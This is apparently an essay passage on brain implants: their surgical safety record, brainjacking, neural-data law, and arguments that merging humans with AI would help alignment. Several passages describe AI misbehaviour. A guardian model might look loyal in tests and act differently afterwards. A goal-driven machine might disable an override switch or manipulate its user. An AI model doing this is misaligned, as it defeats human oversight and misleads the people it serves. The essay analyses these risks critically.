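A kidney doctor who dislikes a program's advice can close the program, but a doctor with a brain implant has had surgery to get it, relies on a company to keep it working, and may need another operation to remove it. Most people who have taken these risks so far had paralysis or another serious illness, and hoped for a benefit that a healthy doctor would not get.

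### The surgical record

In BrainGate, the longest-running trial of an implanted BCI, surgeons place one or two arrays of 96 electrodes in the motor cortex of people with paralysis. Wires connect each array to a metal socket screwed to the skull. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 people who received the device between 2004 and 2021 and had it for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They had 342 medical problems in that time, most of them common in people with paralysis, such as urinary infections. The researchers linked 68 to the device or the surgery, or about two per year of use. Half of the 68 were skin problems around the wound or socket, and six of the 68 were serious. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device, and it caused no infections inside the skull.

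Two participants, both with earlier brain injuries, had seizures four days after surgery. One had received no preventive medicine and the other had missed two doses. A third had a blood clot in the lungs while doctors were withholding his usual blood thinner. All three recovered. More than 18 months after his operation, a fourth had seizures that would not stop, and doctors never found the cause. The review *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* (2026) reports no evidence that the devices caused epileptic activity. This finding seems too reassuring, because one of the two men with early seizures had bled slightly around an array during surgery.

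Removing the implants also carries risks. Surgeons took out the arrays of five participants who had finished the trial, three of them without complications. In one of the other two, a piece of tissue about five millimetres across came away with the array, and it included some of the brain's surface. In the other, the surgeon judged it unsafe to remove an entire wire and may have left part of it behind. Neither patient had symptoms as a result.

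Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, set these results beside those of newer trials:

| Device | People | Time followed | Events linked to the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate (electrodes in brain tissue) | 14 | 33 years combined | 68, six of them serious |
| SWITCH (electrodes in a vein) | 4 | 12 months each | 8, all mild |
| Stimulating electrodes in brain tissue | 5 | 27 years combined | 53 sensations that outlasted the stimulation |

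The counts do not show which device is safest. The stimulation study counted brief tingles that needed no treatment, the longest lasting nine and a half minutes. The people with electrodes in a vein had to take anti-clotting drugs for a year, and nobody knows how well surgeons could remove such a device after many years.

The groups are also too small to rule out rare but serious harms. If the BrainGate device gave one person in ten a brain infection, there would still be a 23% chance that no one in a trial of 14 people got one. With four people, the chance would be 66%.

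### Hardware that wears out

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In the following weeks, some of the fine threads that carry its electrodes pulled back out of his brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80–85% of the electrodes stopped working. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second recipient's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals, around twice the share still working in Arbaugh.

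Neuralink restored Arbaugh's control of the cursor by changing the software, which shows that a device can perform well even when much of its hardware has failed. Xing and colleagues describe a similar gap between performance and physical condition. They examined 980 electrodes that had been implanted in three people for about three to six years, and found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips. The relation between this damage and electrical performance differed between types of electrode. A weak signal also does not prove that the brain is injured, since a loose connection can weaken the signal too.

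Neuralink's trials had 21 participants in January 2026, by Tesla North's count, and now have more than 30. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start what the company calls the first *pivotal* trial of an implanted BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is designed to support an application for approval. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant.

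### Healthy users

Rubin and colleagues consider the balance of risk and benefit favourable for "appropriately selected individuals". Arbaugh's case shows why a patient might agree. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh had spent eight years in a wheelchair, tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth. His only worry about the operation was how much his mother would suffer if it went wrong.

A healthy doctor might have a lower risk of some complications, such as the seizures that followed earlier brain injuries, but even small risks are harder to justify when there is no illness to treat. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives a 1–3% risk of infection for electrodes on the brain's surface, a 0–4% risk of bleeding that causes symptoms, and a risk of permanent damage below 1%. At those rates, operating on 10,000 healthy people would cause 100–300 infections, up to 400 bleeds and fewer than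 100 cases of permanent damage. The implant would save a doctor choosing between patients A and B about a second per decision.

The doctor would also keep the device for much longer than most trial participants have. Someone who got an implant at 35 and retired at 65 would have it for 30 years, nearly as long as the combined total for all 14 BrainGate participants. No implant has a record that long, so the doctor should expect at least one replacement.

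### Brainjacking

*Brainjacking* means taking control of someone's brain implant without permission. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, explain why it is plausible. A typical deep brain stimulator has a small unit in the chest with a battery, processor, memory and radio antenna. Clinicians set the current with an external programmer, and patients have a simpler one that can adjust it only within limits the clinician has chosen. An attacker might get in through the radio link, a programmer, a software update or a part from a dishonest supplier.

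In 2018, Pugh and colleagues knew of no case in which a deep brain stimulator had been hacked, though they cited documented attacks on insulin pumps, heart pacemakers and brain-computer interfaces. What an attacker could do to a stimulator was therefore partly conjecture, and would depend on where the electrodes were. The simplest attacks, switching the device off or turning it up until it damages tissue, require no knowledge of the patient. With more knowledge, an attacker might bring back symptoms, weaken impulse control, change the patient's mood or reward behaviour the attacker wants. Rewarding behaviour is the most speculative of these, because it needs electrodes in the brain's reward system and precise control over them.

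Suppose an attacker wants patient B to get the kidney. If the doctor uses a screen, the attacker can raise B's survival figure. The doctor may believe it, but a colleague can check it against the hospital's records. If the doctor has an implant that only reads brain activity, the attacker can make the decoder report "B" when the doctor chose A. The doctor can catch this if the system displays the choice and waits for confirmation. If the doctor has an implant that stimulates the brain, the attacker may be able to make the doctor feel surer about B without changing any figure or message. The doctor would then approve B sincerely and could give reasons for the choice.

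Krügel's experiment with ChatGPT showed that people also misjudge how much ordinary advice influences them. But someone else can later read advice given on a screen, whereas the only trace of altered stimulation might be a device log that the attacker has also changed.

Pugh and colleagues describe an imaginary patient, Carl, whose stimulator eases his Parkinson's disease but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker switches it on while he is out, and he sexually harasses someone. The police soon discover the hack, but Carl feels no different once the stimulation stops and begins to wonder whether he can ever be responsible for what he does. If such attacks were common and hard to detect, a doctor with an implant could not be sure that a decision was their own, and could blame a hacker after dishonestly allocating a donor kidney to a friend.

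The intruder might also mean well. In another of their cases, the parents of Betty, who has severe anorexia, consider taking over her stimulator after she decides to stop using it. On some theories of autonomy, this could make her more autonomous if she reflected on her new wish to eat and endorsed it. On others, it could not if she would object to how she acquired that wish. A hospital that secretly adjusted a doctor's stimulator to correct a prejudice would raise the same dispute. Even if the hospital never used this power, having it would make the doctor less free, just as a slave with a kind master is still not free.

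### Defences proposed since 2025

In 2025, researchers at Yale University recommended fairly ordinary protections for implants: checks on who is connecting, encryption, a safe way to install and reverse updates without surgery, and a way to turn off the wireless connection. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) focus on the AI that interprets brain signals. They would confine it to a restricted environment and have specialists attack it to find weaknesses. They would also isolate its chips from one another, because a single processor may contain parts from several suppliers.

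Some of these measures conflict with medical needs. An emergency doctor may have to change a stimulator's settings when the patient is unconscious and cannot supply a password. A fixed upper limit on the current, which no radio message can raise, would prevent the crudest attacks without locking anyone out. An attacker could still shift the patient's mood using currents below that limit, so the hospital would also need to keep a record of the stimulation outside the device.

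### Depending on the maker

Support for an implant can end quickly, and a security flaw found after the manufacturer has closed may never be fixed. The Argus II is an eye implant that gives some blind people limited vision. Its maker, Second Sight, laid off most of its staff in 2020, leaving more than 350 users with devices that it no longer properly supported. Rita Leggett lost her seizure-warning implant when its maker, NeuroVista, collapsed.

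A device can also stop being useful without any company failing. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it then became unreliable and she stopped using it, although engineers found no fault. Xing and colleagues argue that losing a function someone relies on is a safety problem if there is no good substitute, and that clinicians should test a fallback before surgery. The kidney doctor could easily fall back on a screen and mouse.

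Implant users also depend on software updates. Xing and colleagues want safety records to list the dates of each software version, because otherwise investigators may blame an injury on the wrong version. Records of decisions need these dates too. If a new decoder starts to class mild unease as agreement, a doctor's approval rate will rise overnight even though the doctor's judgement hasn't changed. A hospital would need to test each update on practice cases and keep the old version available.

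Xing and colleagues note that the research on abandoned devices establishes no universal legal rule on removal, so who pays for it may depend on the trial agreement, the insurer and the country. A bankrupt company cannot honour a promise to pay, so a hospital that wants its doctors to have implants should set aside the money for removal before the first operation. Doctors should also be free to keep a device that is switched off, because removing it may be riskier than leaving it in place.

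### Laws on brain data

Chile has gone furthest in protecting brain activity through its constitution. A 2021 amendment required the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 the Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, a US company that sells headsets for recording brain activity through the scalp. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company keeping his recordings. The court ordered Emotiv to delete them.

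UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and advises against non-medical use by children. It does not bind governments, so it protects the kidney doctor only if a legislature or employer adopts its principles.

Four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. California's definition includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, while Connecticut's does not. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, and generally excludes people acting as employees. A hospital there could therefore record a doctor's unease at work without breaking that law. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry instead that strict rules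 for all neural data would hold back research, since a rough scalp recording may reveal little more than other personal data.

Three US senators introduced a bill in September 2025 that would order the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject. The FDA's guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces concerns devices that restore movement or sensation, which an implant for a healthy doctor would not do.

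Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses techniques that work outside people's awareness to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain interfaces as one possible means. The Act's rules for AI in medical devices were postponed in July 2026 and do not apply yet.

The European Convention on Human Rights already protects freedom of thought and private life. Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, explain that the right to freedom of thought is absolute, so a state may never force people to reveal or change their inner convictions. But the European Court of Human Rights applies it only to views that are sufficiently serious and coherent. A considered belief that younger patients should come first might qualify, but a brief feeling of unease probably would not. The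 right to private life covers much more, including personal data and the integrity of body and mind, but a state may limit it for reasons such as preventing crime.

### A duty of loyalty for AI that reads the brain

Privacy laws mostly control who gets a recording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this is not enough when an AI system can also act on brain signals, because users cannot see how it interprets them. They propose making it a *fiduciary*, like a doctor or lawyer who must put the client's interests first. The company and its software would have three duties:

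- loyalty, which forbids putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's
- care, which requires thorough testing and monitoring
- confidentiality, which limits sharing to what the user has agreed to

A second program, the *guardian model*, would check each action or data transfer before it happened. For example, if a paralysed person's brain activity suggested that they were about to reach for a cup, the system could prepare the robotic arm, but the guardian would block the arm from moving until the person consciously intended it. Outside reviewers would inspect the guardian, and courts could penalise the company for breaches.

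Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the guardian might learn to look loyal during tests and behave differently afterwards, and that a company short of money might weaken the guardian. It could also become overprotective and refuse to share data with a researcher the user trusts, so they suggest it should usually warn the user instead of refusing. As electrodes degrade, the AI may fill in missing signals and so infer an intention the user never had. A duty of care could require the AI to tell the user which parts it guessed.

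The guardian must also infer from brain signals what the user consciously intends. If the first program mistakes a passing thought for a decision, a guardian trained on similar recordings may make the same mistake. A confirmation button would be a better check, because the user's answer would not depend on either program's reading of the brain.

Loyalty to the user also does not protect anyone else. An implant that calmed a stressed doctor could serve the doctor and still harm patient B. Doctors have duties to their patients that can override their own comfort, and a device that influences medical decisions would have to be held to a similar duty. That would bring back the conflict of interest the proposal is meant to remove.

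### Consent under orders

Consent has less value when the person asking for it controls the other person's career or freedom. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* discusses devices that would detect fatigue or anxiety in soldiers and stimulate the brain to correct it. So far, armed forces have moved mainly towards monitoring. The US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention, and another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet that monitors helicopter pilots.

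Kamienski doubts that informed consent would be enough, because a soldier can agree to use the device without knowing what it does from one moment to the next. He compares the device to autocorrect, which sometimes changes a writer's meaning before the writer notices. He thinks such devices could not implant goals but might narrow the options a soldier considers. If a misread signal then contributed to an unlawful attack, the soldier, the commander and the manufacturer could each blame the others.

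Military rank makes the problem worse. A soldier may have a formal right to refuse and still expect to lose a promotion or a place in the unit. Stimulation that reduces anxiety might also make a soldier less likely to question an unlawful order, which would benefit the commander offering the device. An independent doctor could ask for consent in private and not tell commanders who refused, but this would not work for a role that requires the device.

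Ligthart and colleagues analyse a similar offer to prisoners, who might get parole if they accept a device that suppresses violent or sexual impulses. The device could help someone who hates those impulses to live as they wish. It would also interfere less than drugs that suppress sexual desire all day, because it would act only when it detected an impulse, and the offender could take more control as rehabilitation succeeded. But a prisoner might accept it mainly to leave prison.

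A hospital could put milder pressure of the same kind on its doctors by calling implants voluntary but letting only doctors with implants allocate kidneys. For the choice to be voluntary, it would have to offer equal work and pay to doctors who refuse.

### Implants as a tool of repression

Some people who study threats to humanity's long-term future fear that BCIs, if governments could use them without consent, would make dictatorships permanent. They argue that dictators fall partly because they cannot tell who secretly opposes them. Devices that read thoughts would expose opponents, and devices that stimulate the brain could punish or prevent disloyal feelings. Democracies would still sometimes become dictatorships but would no longer change back, so the number of countries trapped under dictatorship would grow over time.

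Present technology is far from letting a government read or control its population's thoughts through brain implants. Kunz and colleagues could not decode free thought even from cooperative volunteers with electrodes in their brains, and the stimulation experiment on generosity changed about one choice in 100. A government would also have to operate on millions of people and replace the hardware when it failed, which would cost much more than using phones and informers.

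Accuracy would also be a problem. If 100 people in a town of 10,000 opposed the government, a decoder that caught 70% of them but wrongly flagged 30% of everyone else would flag 3,040 people, only 70 of them opponents. This would be little help in finding opponents, but a government might still use the decoder to frighten people, because citizens who believed it worked would be afraid to criticise the government even in private.

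Repressive use could begin with crude headsets and people who cannot easily refuse them, such as prisoners, soldiers and state employees. Laws that protect only patients and consumers would not cover many of them. Bans on compulsory brain monitoring at work and in custody would protect them more directly, although a government that had already stopped obeying its courts could ignore such bans.

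## Software and implants compared, and the case for merging with AI

A healthy person might accept brain surgery and the risk of hacking if an implant were the only way to keep control of AI. Elon Musk has said that Neuralink's purpose is to help with AI alignment. He and others hope to join people and AI so closely that they act as one agent, which people in Silicon Valley call *the merge*.

### Why some people want to merge

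Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, gave a full account of Musk's thinking in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). The argument starts with how slow language is. A passage from the post, reproduced on organism.earth, compares speech to data compression that loses detail, because the speaker reduces a thought to words and the listener has to guess the rest. A doctor may have ten reservations about giving a kidney to patient B, but the program receives only the answer "A". As AI gets faster, waiting for such brief instructions slows it down more, and people come under pressure to let it act on its own. A fast enough link between brain and computer would let people keep up.

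Musk also expects the link to change what counts as the person. He describes AI as a third layer of the mind, added to the limbic system, which handles drives such as hunger, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. Just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "My limbic system is hungry", they would feel that they had solved a problem when their AI layer solved it, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an inner conflict. Urban at first imagined the AI as a voice in his head, then concluded, "The AI would be me. Fully." If so, people would have no separate machine to lose control to.

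Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bases his case for merging on the risk of conflict rather than on speed. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he expects superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He argues that people and AI will fight if both want to be the dominant species, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He wants "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. He says the merge might involve electrodes, or people might just become close friends with a chatbot. Hyperdimensional's more recent essay *Humanity's Next Leap* also argues that people will need a faster fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world.

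Together these arguments make a serious case for merging. If nobody can stop superhuman AI, and outside control weakens as AI gets faster, people may be safer as part of the system than as its supervisors. But the team of humans and AI that Altman proposes needs an AI that cares about people. Such an AI would be much less of a threat even if it stayed separate, and connecting an indifferent AI to someone's brain would not make it care.

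### What the companies have built

Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, uses it to move a cursor and can type to a chatbot as other people do with a mouse. Vance overstates what the device does when he describes Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain. John-Anyaehie (2026), in *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control*, reports that Neuralink's next study, which also tests computer control by people with severe paralysis, is open for enrolment.

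In 2017 Musk predicted that healthy people could get implants within eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* objected that he had not explained how to get from crude brain recordings to the device he imagined. Nearly ten years later, Neuralink's trials still recruit people with serious illnesses or injuries.

Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and others in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes the company's plan to detect brain activity with ultrasound. Today's electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can penetrate many centimetres and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but a cube of brain tissue that wide can hold dozens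 of neurons. Merge Labs therefore wants to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect.

The company has not said how it would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, so it would still require surgery. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work will probably take "many years".

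Ultrasound may also be able to change brain activity, though Altman may not want that. Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, quotes him as saying he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, then adding, "Maybe I want read-only."

Other companies want to avoid surgery. Constantin reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. Aleph, which is developing similar hardware, argues in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. It has published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain, taken through the skull, but this falls far short of decoding thoughts.

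Software would have to fill the gaps in these signals. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says fast brain interfaces will benefit from AI that can interpret what a user intends from limited and noisy signals. Bashkansky (2026) has joined Conduit, a company that trains AI to turn brain recordings made outside the head into text. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, she imagines how using such AI might feel in 2027. In her sketch, a chart's labels confuse her, and a model turns her confusion into an instruction to relabel it. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and her AI agent decides to update another chart so she can show it to her guest.

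Bashkansky presents this future as attractive, and it may be for charts, since she can throw away any she does not want. But nobody in the story decides to update the second chart. One program turns her passing thought into a prompt, and another chooses a task. If a kidney program worked this way, a doctor who briefly pictured patient A's children could trigger a booking.

### What could be connected

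The pseudonymous blogger niplav looked for a clear explanation of how merging with AI would make it safer and did not find one. niplav's essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* therefore works out what "merging" could mean and suggests three things a person might contribute to a joint system.

**Values.** The machine presents possible outcomes, the person's brain activity shows how desirable they find each one, and the machine looks for ways to reach the best. This is preference elicitation with a different input device. A device that could read a person's values directly from the brain would do more, but niplav doubts that the brain stores what people ultimately want separately from their plans and habits.

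**Thinking.** People take over the parts of an AI system most likely to go wrong. For example, people with BCIs could make the long-term plans and leave the short-term ones to the machine. A transplant service could already divide its work this way, with a committee setting the allocation policy and a program working out the kidney swaps.

**A power to override** lets the person stop what the machine was about to do or replace it with a different action. As with an off switch, the machine may have a reason to disable it.

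In all three cases, a person at a keyboard could probably do the same things more slowly. A BCI might make some of them easier, such as following a machine's reasoning as it happens and noticing that the machine is hiding something. But the machine would have to translate its reasoning into a form the brain can use, and nobody has shown how to do that.

A closer connection could still differ from a keyboard in how much the brain and the AI adapt to each other. In *On The Verge of the Hybrid Mind* (2021), Soekadar, Chandler and colleagues call a system a *hybrid mind* if a brain and an AI exchange information in both directions and adjust to each other. They think simple versions already exist. In one of their experiments, a wheelchair user wore sensors that picked up brain signals and eye movements. When the system detected that the user intended to grasp a water bottle, a robotic arm with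 a camera found and gripped the bottle, and could then bring it to the user's mouth.

This is a good division of labour, since the user chooses the goal and the machine works out the movements. The user can also check the result easily by seeing whether the bottle is coming. With moral choices, mutual adaptation would make control harder to trace. After a year, a doctor might have learned to produce the signals the program recognises, while the program had learned to predict the doctor's usual choices. When they agreed on patient A, it would be hard to tell which of them had adapted to the other.

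### An implant for a doctor with one kidney

One proposal comes close to the arrangement in the kidney example. Renaud (2025), in *A Constructive, Christian, Ethical Response to Brain–Computer Interfaces like Neuralink’s and AI*, imagines Dr Smith, an emergency doctor who has one donor kidney for two matching patients: an 80-year-old professor whose kidneys are failing with age and a 20-year-old student whose kidney trouble comes from heavy drinking. A brain–computer interface (BCI) connects Dr Smith to a set of *conditional preference networks*.

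A conditional preference network stores preferences as rules instead of weights. A rule can depend on the circumstances, for example:

- if the patient is getting worse quickly, prefer this kidney to waiting
- if the patient is stable, prefer waiting for a better match

Each rule applies when everything else is equal. To find the best outcome, the program goes through the features in order, starting with those that affect preferences about other features, and picks the preferred value for each. This method handles some conditions that a simple weighted sum leaves out, and doctors may find rules easier to state than numbers.

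However, the basic version often cannot compare two actual patients. Suppose the rules are "prefer the younger patient" and "prefer the patient who has waited longer". A young patient who has waited six years ranks above both a young patient who has waited one year and an old patient who has waited six. But if patient A is younger and patient B has waited longer, the rules do not rank them, because each rule applies only when everything else is equal. A program could then hand the case to the doctor. To rank the patients itself, it would need another rule about whether age or waiting time matters more.

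Renaud would give Dr Smith several networks to consult, representing the hospital's protocol, the law and professional standards. Another would represent the Son of God, whom the philosopher Immanuel Kant treated as the model of a morally perfect person. One more would represent Dr Smith herself, using data the implant had collected about her reasoning, emotions and motives. She could compare her own preferences with the other networks' answers, or ask for a combined answer that weights each network, but she would still make the decision.

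Only the network that represents Dr Smith requires a brain implant, because a screen can display the hospital's protocol. Renaud includes this network because of Kant's view that people cannot fully know their own motives. Dr Smith may think she favours the professor on medical grounds when her real motive is disgust at the student's drinking, and an implant might reveal this. Renaud admits that the technology does not exist and may never exist. As evidence that it might, she cites research in which judgements about moral violations involved different brain regions from judgements about breaches of social convention. But knowing that Dr Smith is making a moral judgement would not show whether disgust had distorted it.

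The design leaves the choice with the doctor and shows her where the different sources of advice conflict, which is better than giving her a single recommendation. The Son of God network could undermine this, because if a supposedly perfect moral agent disagrees with her, she may find it hard to treat its answer as one more piece of advice. Somebody also has to program the network, and Renaud expects different religious traditions to build different versions.

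### Supervising twice as fast

A BCI that only speeds up what people already do offers what niplav calls a constant factor, and its advantage can disappear quickly. Suppose an AI system makes 100 decisions an hour and a person can check 20 of them. An implant that makes the person twice as fast raises the share checked from 20% to 40%. If the AI system then doubles its speed, the share falls back to 20%.

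The same reasoning shows how much time an implant would buy. If the AI's output doubles every *T* years and the implant makes people *k* times as fast, then:

time gained = *T* × log₂ *k*

If the output doubles every year, a twofold advantage lasts one year and a tenfold advantage lasts 3.3 years. Saving one second of a seven-second choice gives an advantage, *k*, of about 1.17, which lasts less than three months. For a doctor who spends 30 minutes on a real offer, the advantage from saving one second lasts about seven hours.

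An implant that improved thinking itself could do much better. It might enlarge working memory, or let its user send someone a whole mental model instead of explaining it. But people who make AI more powerful could use the same implants as people who make it safer. Unless the implants also made their users wiser, or went mainly to safety researchers, both kinds of work would speed up together.

A temporary advantage could still matter if it came at the right time, for example by letting researchers finish a safety test before a company released a dangerous model. Faster computers also do not always create more decisions to check. A faster program does not increase the supply of donor kidneys, so the doctor does not fall further behind. The constant-factor argument is therefore weak in transplantation, but so is the case for an implant, because the doctor already has time to check every decision.

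### Removing or manipulating the person

A link between a person and a machine, however fast, protects the person only if the machine keeps accepting their corrections. A machine with a fixed goal that differs from the person's has a reason to remove them from the system or influence their decisions, because they can change its plans. So niplav concludes that merging helps only if the machine already shares the person's values or is not trying to maximise something. A machine that is uncertain what people want, like the one in the off-switch game, might leave the person in place, but this protection comes from the machine's design, not from the link.

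A device that stimulates the brain would make manipulation easier. People have long dealt with others trying to mislead them with words, and have some defences against it. As far as niplav knows, the brain has no comparable defence against signals that act directly on its neurons. Limiting the device to a few brain regions might not prevent manipulation, because those regions are connected to the rest of the brain.

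A device that only reads brain activity avoids this danger. It would still give the machine more data about how the person reacts, which the machine could use to choose what to show on the screen. Ordinary software carries some of this risk too.

Musk's picture of the AI as a layer of the mind does not answer the objection. The cortex and the limbic system can coexist partly because, as niplav points out, the limbic system is not a more intelligent planner with different goals. The feeling of unity that Musk wants would also remove a safeguard. A doctor who reads "Patient B" on a screen knows that a program suggested it and can ask why, but would have no reason to ask if the thought of patient B just came to mind. Krügel's experiment showed that people already mistake a chatbot's moral advice for their own opinion, even when they have just read it on a page.

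### How much of the merged mind would be human

Sotala and Yampolskiy report Hugo de Garis's objection that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that joining them would be pointless, because the result would hardly differ from an AI on its own. Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, made a similar argument and thought the connection would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

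Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that much depends on what people add to their brains. An artificial extension that worked like a brain and joined up with it gradually might leave its user's values much the same, while a program that worked very differently might change them. Nobody has built such a brainlike extension, and the AI systems that companies now hope to connect to people were not developed by copying a human brain.

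The size of the human part also matters less than its role. A doctor who chooses which of two patients gets a kidney contributes one bit to a decision that may have taken a computer billions of calculations, but that bit determines the outcome. A tiny human component could therefore stay in charge of a much larger machine, provided the machine kept acting on the human component's decisions. De Garis's argument shows that merging would not guarantee this control, but it does not show that such control is impossible.

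Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the future Altman hopes for would itself end humanity, because the species would either die out or survive only by turning into something else. This argument seems too strong when applied to someone who uses an implant to move a cursor. It is more convincing against Urban's version of merging, in which the AI becomes the person "fully", because that leaves open how many of the person's earlier values would remain.

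### Competition from AI without people

Even a merged system that worked well might lose to an AI working alone. Once AI is better than people at most of a task, the person becomes the slowest component, and the AI may also have to spend time translating unfamiliar ideas into ones the person can understand.

Suppose a planning task takes an hour, of which the AI needs 54 minutes and the person six. The AI then becomes 100 times as fast.

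| | Time for the task |
|---|---|
| AI and a person | 6 minutes 32 seconds |
| AI and a person whom an implant makes twice as fast | 3 minutes 32 seconds |
| AI alone | 32 seconds |

The implant nearly halves the team's time, but the team still takes more than six times as long as the AI alone. A trading firm or an army that relied on such teams would face pressure to remove the people from them. Sotala and Yampolskiy made the same point about high-speed trading, where programs already decide too quickly for anyone to approve each trade.

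Laws can protect the human role in places such as hospitals by requiring a person's approval, but a person can give that approval with a computer mouse as well as with an implant. Where no such law exists, an implant would have to make people fast enough to compete with AI by themselves, and a link to an unchanged human brain would not do that.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are more sympathetic to merging than most of these critics, but their support is limited. They thought enhancing people could "somewhat reduce" the risk from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Among these enhancements they preferred *uploading*, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. One reason was that people who remained partly biological would be slowed down by their biological parts. They expected AGI to outpace even uploaded minds eventually, so they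 saw uploading mainly as a way to gain time for other safety work.

### Whether implants would arrive in time

Buying time works only if the technology arrives first. In January 2023, 16 researchers and other specialists spent two hours considering how brain technology might help with AI alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes the six groups of ideas they came up with:

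- using BCIs to extract more of what people know and value
- enhancing people's abilities
- studying how people form values
- combining human and machine thinking, which the participants called *cyborgism*
- copying whole brains onto computers
- using brain signals as rewards for training AI

Separate teams then ranked the ideas by how long they would take, how feasible they were and how much they would help if they worked. The ideas they expected to help most were also the ones they ranked least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism, the closest of the six to a merge, was an exception because the participants expected it to be slow and difficult but not to help very much even if it succeeded.

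These rankings are informed guesses about only six broad categories, and another group might have ordered them differently. The participants estimated development times on the generous assumption that neuroscience would progress very well, and they still thought the hardware might arrive after AGI.

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did then. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Merge Labs has no product and expects many years of research, so on this forecast a merge would come far too late.

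Other forecasters expect more time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050. That might leave time to develop better brain interfaces, though they would also have to be safe enough for healthy people.

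AI might speed up work on brain interfaces, as OpenAI hopes it will at Merge Labs. But if designing an implant required very powerful AI, people would have to trust that AI before the implant could help them control it. The workshop participants also suggested slowing AI development so that brain technology could catch up. A world able to do that would already have considerable control over AI, and could use the extra time to work on safety methods that do not require surgery.

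### Software, reading devices and stimulating implants

For an ordinary decision, such as a doctor's choice between two patients, the comparison looks different because it does not depend on what superhuman AI might do. In the table, a read-only BCI can be a headset or an implant, and a read-write implant both records brain activity and stimulates the brain.

| | Software | Read-only BCI | Read-write implant |
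|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a second to enter a choice | Might save up to that second | Same for entering a choice, though stimulation can react in a fraction of a second |
| Judgement captured | A deliberate choice, with reasons if the system asks for them | A deliberate choice or a passing reaction, depending on the design | The same, but stimulation may have altered it |
| Influence on the user | Through advice and the way the screen presents it | Through advice, which the program can adapt to the user's reactions | Through advice and directly through the brain |
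| Reversibility | Close the program | Take off the headset, or have surgery to remove an implant | Switch off the stimulation, with surgery for removal |
| Ease of inspection | Colleagues can read the advice and the recorded choice | Colleagues also have to trust the decoder | A log can show the current but not its effect on a judgement |
| Security | An attacker can change the advice or the recorded choice | An attacker can also steal brain recordings | An attacker may also change the user's mood or judgement |
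| Consent | Terms of use and working conditions | Also covers brain data, and surgery for an implant | Also covers stimulation, which may affect later consent |
| Availability | Hospitals use it now | Headsets are on sale, and implants are in trials for patients | Doctors use it to treat some illnesses, but not to support decisions |

Speed matters little for a choice like this. Security is a disadvantage of implants, particularly because of brainjacking, but better engineering could reduce that risk. The rows on judgement, influence and inspection matter more because they show whether the person's answer can serve as a check on the machine.

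A read-only BCI adds to what software captures only when it reads a reaction the doctor has not chosen to express. That reaction may not be the doctor's considered judgement, so it is a poor substitute for a decision.

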